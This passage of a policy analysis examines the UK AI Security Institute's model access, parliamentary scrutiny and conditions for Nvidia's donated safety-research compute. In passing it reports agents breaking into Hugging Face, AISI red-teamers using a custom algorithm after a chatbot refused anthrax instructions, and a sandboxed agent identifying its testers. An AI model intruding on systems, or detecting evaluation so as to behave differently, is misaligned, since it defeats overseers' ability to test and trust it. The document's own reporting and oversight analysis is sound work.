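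MPs pressed harder in 2026. The chair of the Commons science committee asked in a letter of 4 September, published on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 13 October, the day before Nvidia's pledge, Byrne's committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about how they work with AISI. AISI then appeared before the MPs alongside senior officials, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

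The government had set out its response the day before that hearing. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models again, after work with developers and the US government. The government promised to consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. It also promised to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, and said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

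Ministers then tabled a new clause to the bill. In an opinion article for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to carry out tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. The law could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model.

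A power like this would help if a developer refused to cooperate for its own reasons. It would have helped much less in September, because Anthropic would have faced a British demand for the model and an American request to withhold it, and an American company would normally put its own government first. The route through customers also requires British companies to be using the model. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so no British energy company would have been using it, and the law would have had little to apply to.

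Smith worries that the powers would make companies slower to release models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. These figures suggest a fairly modest effect. Britain had no law specifically on frontier AI safety at the time, so something else must have caused most of its delays. If such a law raised Britain's rate to the EU's, about four more releases in every hundred would be delayed or withheld. The harm would be greater if those four were the most capable models, which are also the ones AISI most needs to see.

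In its report of 18 November, the business committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

On 30 November Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, including independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the AI labs. These experts would see much more than a tester who receives a finished model, but they would need the company's permission to enter the building and perhaps to publish. Byrne pointed out in the same exchange that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

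In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House, a magazine about Parliament, Taylor (2026) asks whether AISI is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. Taylor credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as those countries develop more powerful agents, but thinks it is on a "delicate path". Companies may share less with AISI if they expect it to use the information against them. That is a good reason to give the power to compel access to a separate regulator, which could call on AISI's scientists when a company refused.

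### Testing other countries' models

No British-owned company builds leading general-purpose AI models. Some conclude that Britain lacks leverage, since it depends on models from the United States and China and must keep their developers willing to share them. Others conclude that AISI is more credible than a tester in a country with a national champion to protect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can act as an "honest broker" partly because neither AI superpower created it.

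The events of September support the argument about leverage, because AISI lost access overnight and had to wait for the US government to reverse its decision. Britain still has some influence, because developers want to know about the flaws that AISI finds, and some want governments to intervene. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading labs were worried about how quickly AI was advancing and had said that intervention was needed. This gives Britain influence over a company only while that company remains worried.

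There is also some evidence that AISI is credible. Other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its testing framework, Inspect, which shows that foreign experts trust its engineering. Trust in its verdicts is harder to measure, and would matter most when a verdict hurt a company that Britain wanted to please.

Google DeepMind is the best test of both arguments. Its headquarters are in London, so British law applies to its offices and many of its researchers. But its American parent, Alphabet, decides where to train its models and when to release them. The reports about the White House's request name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The request may have left out DeepMind because of its British base, or because DeepMind had no new model to worry the White House at the time. The official's stated reason would also cover DeepMind, since Alphabet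 is American, so the London headquarters may not protect AISI's access to DeepMind's models.

DeepMind also weakens the claim that Britain has no champion, because any British government would hate to see it leave, even though its owner is foreign. Burnham spoke to its chair, Demis Hassabis, the day before AISI's directors wrote their letter. AISI has a research agreement with DeepMind, and some of its senior staff used to work there. These ties probably improve the institute's work, because people who have built large models know where to look for faults. They also give readers more reason to want proof that AISI treats DeepMind like any other company. The most convincing proof would be for AISI to run the same tests on DeepMind's and its competitors' models and publish the results together.

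Nvidia, by contrast, supplies chips to almost everyone and also releases its own AI models, including the open Nemotron family. AISI can download and test an open model without asking Nvidia, so the company has little control over access. It would have more control over a study of Sentry because of the hardware and licence terms.

Nvidia could not easily use its chips to punish AISI for a bad report. The institute almost certainly runs some of its tests on Nvidia chips, as nearly every AI laboratory does. But Nvidia could cut it off only by no longer supplying the supercomputers or cloud companies that serve it, which would cut off all their other users too. The publicity would hurt Nvidia far more than one critical report on a model it gives away.

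Pressure through ministers is more plausible. A minister hoping for another Nvidia investment in Britain might ask AISI to delay a critical report until after the announcement, and Nvidia would not need to request this or even know about it. AISI would find it hard to refuse because its legal independence is weak. The same risk arises with every large investor, so protecting AISI from ministers would do more for its credibility than avoiding Nvidia's products.

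Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less reliant on access to unreleased models. They want it to support British companies that test and certify AI, for example by maintaining Inspect and helping the government decide what standards such companies should meet. Some of this would be valuable whoever controlled the models, but it could damage the neutrality they praise. The government thinks the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If AISI's job included helping that industry grow, Britain would have national champions whose work AISI was both promoting and judging.

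### How the pledge could reach AISI

The pledge gives Nvidia no say over who runs AISI, how much funding it gets or which models it can access. Any influence would have to come through the research community AISI belongs to, and would affect how it does its technical work.

Shared benchmarks are one way the dependence could reach AISI. A university team might write a test on the donated machines using Nvidia's runtime, and AISI might adopt it to save time. AISI is better placed than most to notice if the test favours one company's approach, because its staff write their own attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused.

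The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also been candid about the weaknesses of its own tools. In April 2026 it described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, identified a human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can tell who is testing it might behave better than usual. AISI published this about its own platform, which is a reason to expect it to report similar problems with Nvidia's.

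Industry influence could also reach AISI through its staff. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and some of its future recruits will come from groups that spent years using Nvidia's compute. They will know Nvidia's tools well, but so does almost everyone who works in AI. The movement of people between government and frontier developers is a bigger concern, because AISI judges those developers' products. AISI pays less than the private sector, so some of its staff may hope to return to a developer. The science committee's chair has raised a related worry about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role. AISI still needs to hire from industry, because it would struggle to find enough people elsewhere who understand frontier models.

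The effect on grants could be larger. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its funding for outside research is more than £15 million. Nvidia's compute has a stated value of about £38 million a year, so in one year Nvidia could offer researchers roughly two and a half times that total. The comparison overstates Nvidia's contribution, because Nvidia set the price of its own compute and chip-hours can't pay salaries as a grant can. Still, a young researcher deciding what to study will notice who offers the most. If AISI wanted work on deception and Nvidia's programme favoured containment, AISI might find fewer good applicants for its own grants.

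AISI also relies on other people's research for ideas it hasn't had time to develop, and a university with donated chips could easily produce better safety techniques. On balance the gift should help AISI, because it will have more research to draw on. But that research could be uneven, with plenty of evidence on how to block an agent's forbidden actions and much less on why the agent attempts them.

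## Conditions that would answer the warning

British universities and research funders could remove most of Nvidia's potential influence over safety standards by adding a few cheap terms to the contracts. Dependence on Nvidia's compute is harder to fix, because even researchers who have protected their independence will need about £38 million a year to replace it when the pledge ends.

The two remedies in the City AM article both come from the Forrester analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay, who says that AISI and DSIT should "insist on open publication" and tie the research to "the national evaluation agenda". Four more conditions would address problems that his remedies do not.

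| Condition | Limits influence over standards | Reduces dependence on supply | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Yes | No | Universities, UKRI |
| National evaluation agenda | Partly | No | The government, AISI |
| Public allocation of the compute | Yes | No | UKRI, if Nvidia agrees |
| Freedom to use other tools | Yes | A little | Universities, UKRI |
| Repeating important tests on a second stack | Yes | A little | AISI, UKRI, universities |
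| Funded plan for 2031 | A little | Yes, except in an embargo | The government |

Nvidia could reject any of these terms, since nothing obliges it to give Britain compute. But ministers have already thanked it in public, and withdrawing because researchers wanted to publish freely would look terrible. The best time to ask for these terms is before anyone signs, because a university that has already hired ten people to use the chips can't credibly threaten to give up the chips.

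### Open publication

Open publication should mean that researchers can release their results without the supplier's approval, along with everything another team would need to repeat the work, including the tasks, the scoring code, the software versions and the records of what each agent did. Final scores alone would not be enough, because nobody could tell from a score of 95 per cent that the log had missed a fifth of the forbidden actions.

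Open publication would make it hard for anyone to hide a bad result, and would let outsiders find faults in a benchmark before a regulator adopted it. It would not affect which questions researchers ask. Fifty teams could publish openly on sandboxes, for example, without any of them studying whether agents deceive their users.

The main obstacle is staff time, since preparing code for others to use is slow and earns academics little credit. Publication also carries some risk. Working attacks on agents help attackers, and developers may train their models on a published test, deliberately or not, which makes later scores meaningless. Researchers can reduce both risks by keeping some tasks private and letting a body such as AISI run them.

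An AI developer may have good reason to redact an outside evaluator's report, because the evaluator may have seen company secrets. But a university team that uses Nvidia's chips to test an open model sees no secrets, so Nvidia has no good reason to read or edit the paper before publication. A team that finds a security hole in Sentry could still give Nvidia 90 days to fix it before publishing, as security researchers often do. Nvidia would also have to waive any licence term that stops researchers from disclosing how well Sentry performs.

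Publishing the research does not secure Britain's supply of computing power. If the United States stopped new chips from reaching Britain, or the gift ended with nothing to replace it, every paper would still be online, and a team in Canada could download a British benchmark and continue the work. But the British team that wrote the benchmark might have no machines to run it on.

### The national evaluation agenda

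Bandyopadhyay did not explain what he meant by the national evaluation agenda, and the British government does not appear to have published anything under that name. Such an agenda would list the risks Britain wants to measure, the order in which to measure them and the standard of evidence for each.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research agenda is the nearest thing to a national one, but it is a plan for one organisation and doesn't bind universities. AISI lists evaluating risks to national security and public safety among its tasks. It has also published research priorities for the Alignment Project, a fund it leads for research on making AI systems do what people intend. *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place.

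Those two questions would be a good start for a national agenda. Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry help with the first but hardly at all with the second. If British funders expected progress on both, researchers would have a reason to study why agents misbehave, even though blocked connections are easier to count.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested in November that AISI draw up a research agenda with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. The agenda would cover one or more neglected subjects, such as verifying claims about AI systems, or identifying agents and tracing what they do. Their proposal would fill part of the gap, though it concerns new research more than a common set of tests.

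Writing an agenda would take a small group at AISI perhaps a few months. A regulator could then compare a popular benchmark with the agenda, so that popularity alone didn't decide what counts as safe. But an agenda can be skewed too, for example if ministers who were buying agents for public services left out tests that could embarrass them. Universities would be right to object if the agenda governed all the donated compute, because some of the best safety research will be on problems that no official has thought of. Reserving about half the compute hours for researchers' own ideas would be a reasonable compromise.

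### Who chooses the projects

Most of the donated compute is for the wider safety community, so whoever allocates it will influence the research more than anyone who writes an agenda. If Nvidia chose the projects, it could favour work that used its products without interfering with any results.

AIRR already shows how to keep suppliers out of these decisions. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE as partners, but UKRI and the government award the time. They do so through several routes, which Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and other official guidance describe:

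- The Gateway route offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months to researchers from universities, companies and other organisations.
- Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 chip-hours. Staff from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade review applications weekly, and aim to provide access within two weeks.
- AI Open Access offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours for projects lasting six or 12 months.

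A further route, for innovators, closed to applications in January 2026. According to StartupMag, assessors sorted proposals into three tiers, gave priority to the top tier and could use a partial lottery for the middle one. UKRI and DSIT made the final decisions. A lottery suits donated supercomputer time because nobody can influence a random draw and because reviewers are poor at separating proposals of similar quality.

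UKRI would need more reviewers to handle Nvidia's gift. The UK government's *AI Open Access call* offers up to 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI. At $3 per chip-hour, Nvidia's pledge would provide about 16.7 million chip-hours a year, roughly twice as much. That could support 12 projects of the largest size the call allows, or more than 300 of the smallest. If 300 teams applied and three reviewers each spent four hours on every proposal, the reviewing would take 3,600 hours, or about two people's working time for a year, which is small relative to the £38 million of compute they would be allocating.

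Public allocation would also protect researchers' ideas. UKRI's *AIRR DPR guidance* (2026) forbids reviewers to share proposals or use them outside the review. If Nvidia scored the applications itself, it would see unpublished plans for finding flaws in its products and for designing AI that needs fewer of its chips. SOFAIR's researchers might reasonably prefer to keep such plans from Nvidia.

AIRR is fairly open about what it funds. Under the grant terms in Isambard's *Schedule 1*, UKRI publishes the contents of funded proposals, and freedom of information law may require it to release other information. Nvidia's programme should at least publish who received the compute, how much they got and whether they had to use a particular product.

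### How the Alignment Project handles donors

The Alignment Project is a closer comparison, because AI companies and a cloud company contribute to it. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million, with about a fifth (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also support it. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that belongs to the coalition.

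The AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries, funded 60, and published the list of winners. An AISI researcher helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal but did not sit on the panel that judged it. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives avoiding "advocacy bias" as a reason for keeping the researcher off the panel. A selection board made the final decisions.

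However, funders kept some influence. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each funder may score applications by its own criteria. Canada reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research. Funders can also limit publication case by case, and the project tells applicants to check with them before releasing results. An AI developer that funds the project could therefore help decide who studies the dangers of its models, and might have a say in what those researchers publish.

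The first grants don't look like the result of corporate steering. They went to projects in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computing. One winner, the non-profit LawZero, is building an AI system meant to be less like an agent than the products the big developers sell. But the list of winners doesn't show which proposals a funder marked down.

The British programme for Nvidia's compute should copy the project's separation of advisers from judges, but not its scoring by donors. Nvidia could still check that proposed research was legal and would run on the machines. UKRI would be better suited to run the programme than AISI, which has a small technical staff and a lot of testing to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against AISI becoming a research funder.

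The independent allocator should keep the role for all five years. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund only at first. Unless the contract prevented it, Nvidia could agree to an independent allocator in 2026 and bring the work in-house two years later.

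### Freedom to use other tools

The contracts should let recipients run any lawful software, including AISI's Inspect and rivals to OpenShell and Sentry. A cloud operator may require some form of containment to protect a shared data centre from hostile agents, but it does not need to require one company's log as the measure of safety.

Under this condition, Nvidia would lose some publicity for its software and almost nothing else. Setting up alternatives would take researchers some time, and many wouldn't bother, so the operator should have Inspect and at least one non-Nvidia sandbox ready on the machines from the first day.

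Universities could write this freedom into their agreements with the operators. UKRI has more leverage over BOLD and SOFAIR, because it could ask to see their terms with Nvidia before releasing the conditional part of their grants.

The same contracts should settle who owns the research. Under the Alignment Project, researchers own the intellectual property they create and give the project a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to use it. Similar terms would let Nvidia build a university's new safeguard into OpenShell, but not stop AMD or a British start-up from using it in their own products. That would slightly ease the concern about supply, because a safeguard that several companies can use is easier to move to another supplier.

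### Repeating tests on a second stack

If a benchmark works only on Nvidia's products, its results may reflect those products more than the agents being tested. Repeating it on other companies' products would expose the problem. Researchers don't need to repeat every test, and should concentrate on those that a regulator, a hospital or AISI might use to decide whether an agent is safe.

The team should change the runtime first, which it could do on the donated machines, and score outcomes instead of relying on either runtime's log. Changing the chips is more work but would show whether rounding differences had altered the results. It would also prove that the team could move its code if it had to, so it is one of the few measures that protect standards and also help with supply.

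Suppose a test consists of 10,000 simulated attacks, each taking six minutes on eight chips. A full repeat would use 8,000 chip-hours, worth $24,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A single Gateway award would cover this, and UKRI offers these awards on Isambard-AI and Zenith, a Cambridge supercomputer. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips. AIRR's partners also include AMD and Intel, so Zenith may well use another company's chips, though a team would need to confirm this before treating it as a second stack. Repeating a twentieth of the whole programme's work on compute from another source would cost about $2.5 million a year.

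AISI could impose this condition without Nvidia's agreement or any legal power by refusing to adopt a benchmark until somebody had repeated it. UKRI could also set aside money for repeats. Academic journals seldom reward that kind of work, so few researchers would probably do it out of goodwill alone.

### A funded plan for 2031

Only the government can pay for the compute that researchers will need when the pledge ends. If UKRI set aside £7.6 million in each of the pledge's five years, it could fund one further year at the same level, assuming prices stayed the same. That extra year would let doctoral students finish their experiments and let labs bargain with several suppliers instead of accepting whatever Nvidia offered, though it wouldn't replace the gift permanently. Nvidia could help at little cost by giving a year's notice of whether it would renew and by letting teams carry over unused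 hours.

A plan would also protect standards in the pledge's last years. A lab that expects to close without more free chips has a strong reason not to publish an awkward paper about Sentry while Nvidia is deciding whether to continue. It would be freer to publish if another year's compute were already paid for.

Public programmes can end abruptly too. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the Alignment Project's first 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. UKRI would therefore need to put the money in its budget, not just promise future funding. The Alignment Project's grants also couldn't buy replacement machines, because they exclude equipment meant mainly for use after a project finishes.

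AIRR is the obvious alternative, but its largest awards are for "AI for Science". The listed subjects include materials, nuclear fusion, medicine and quantum technology, but not AI safety. A team studying agents might qualify under the broad heading of AI-driven research. The government could settle this by adding agent safety to the list well before 2031. That would need no new money, though other scientists would get fewer computing hours until AIRR expanded.

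None of these conditions would get new chips into Britain during an American embargo, however much UKRI had saved. AIRR could guarantee safety researchers a share of the machines already in the country. Any further protection would have to come from diplomacy or a British chip industry, neither of which a contract with a university can provide.
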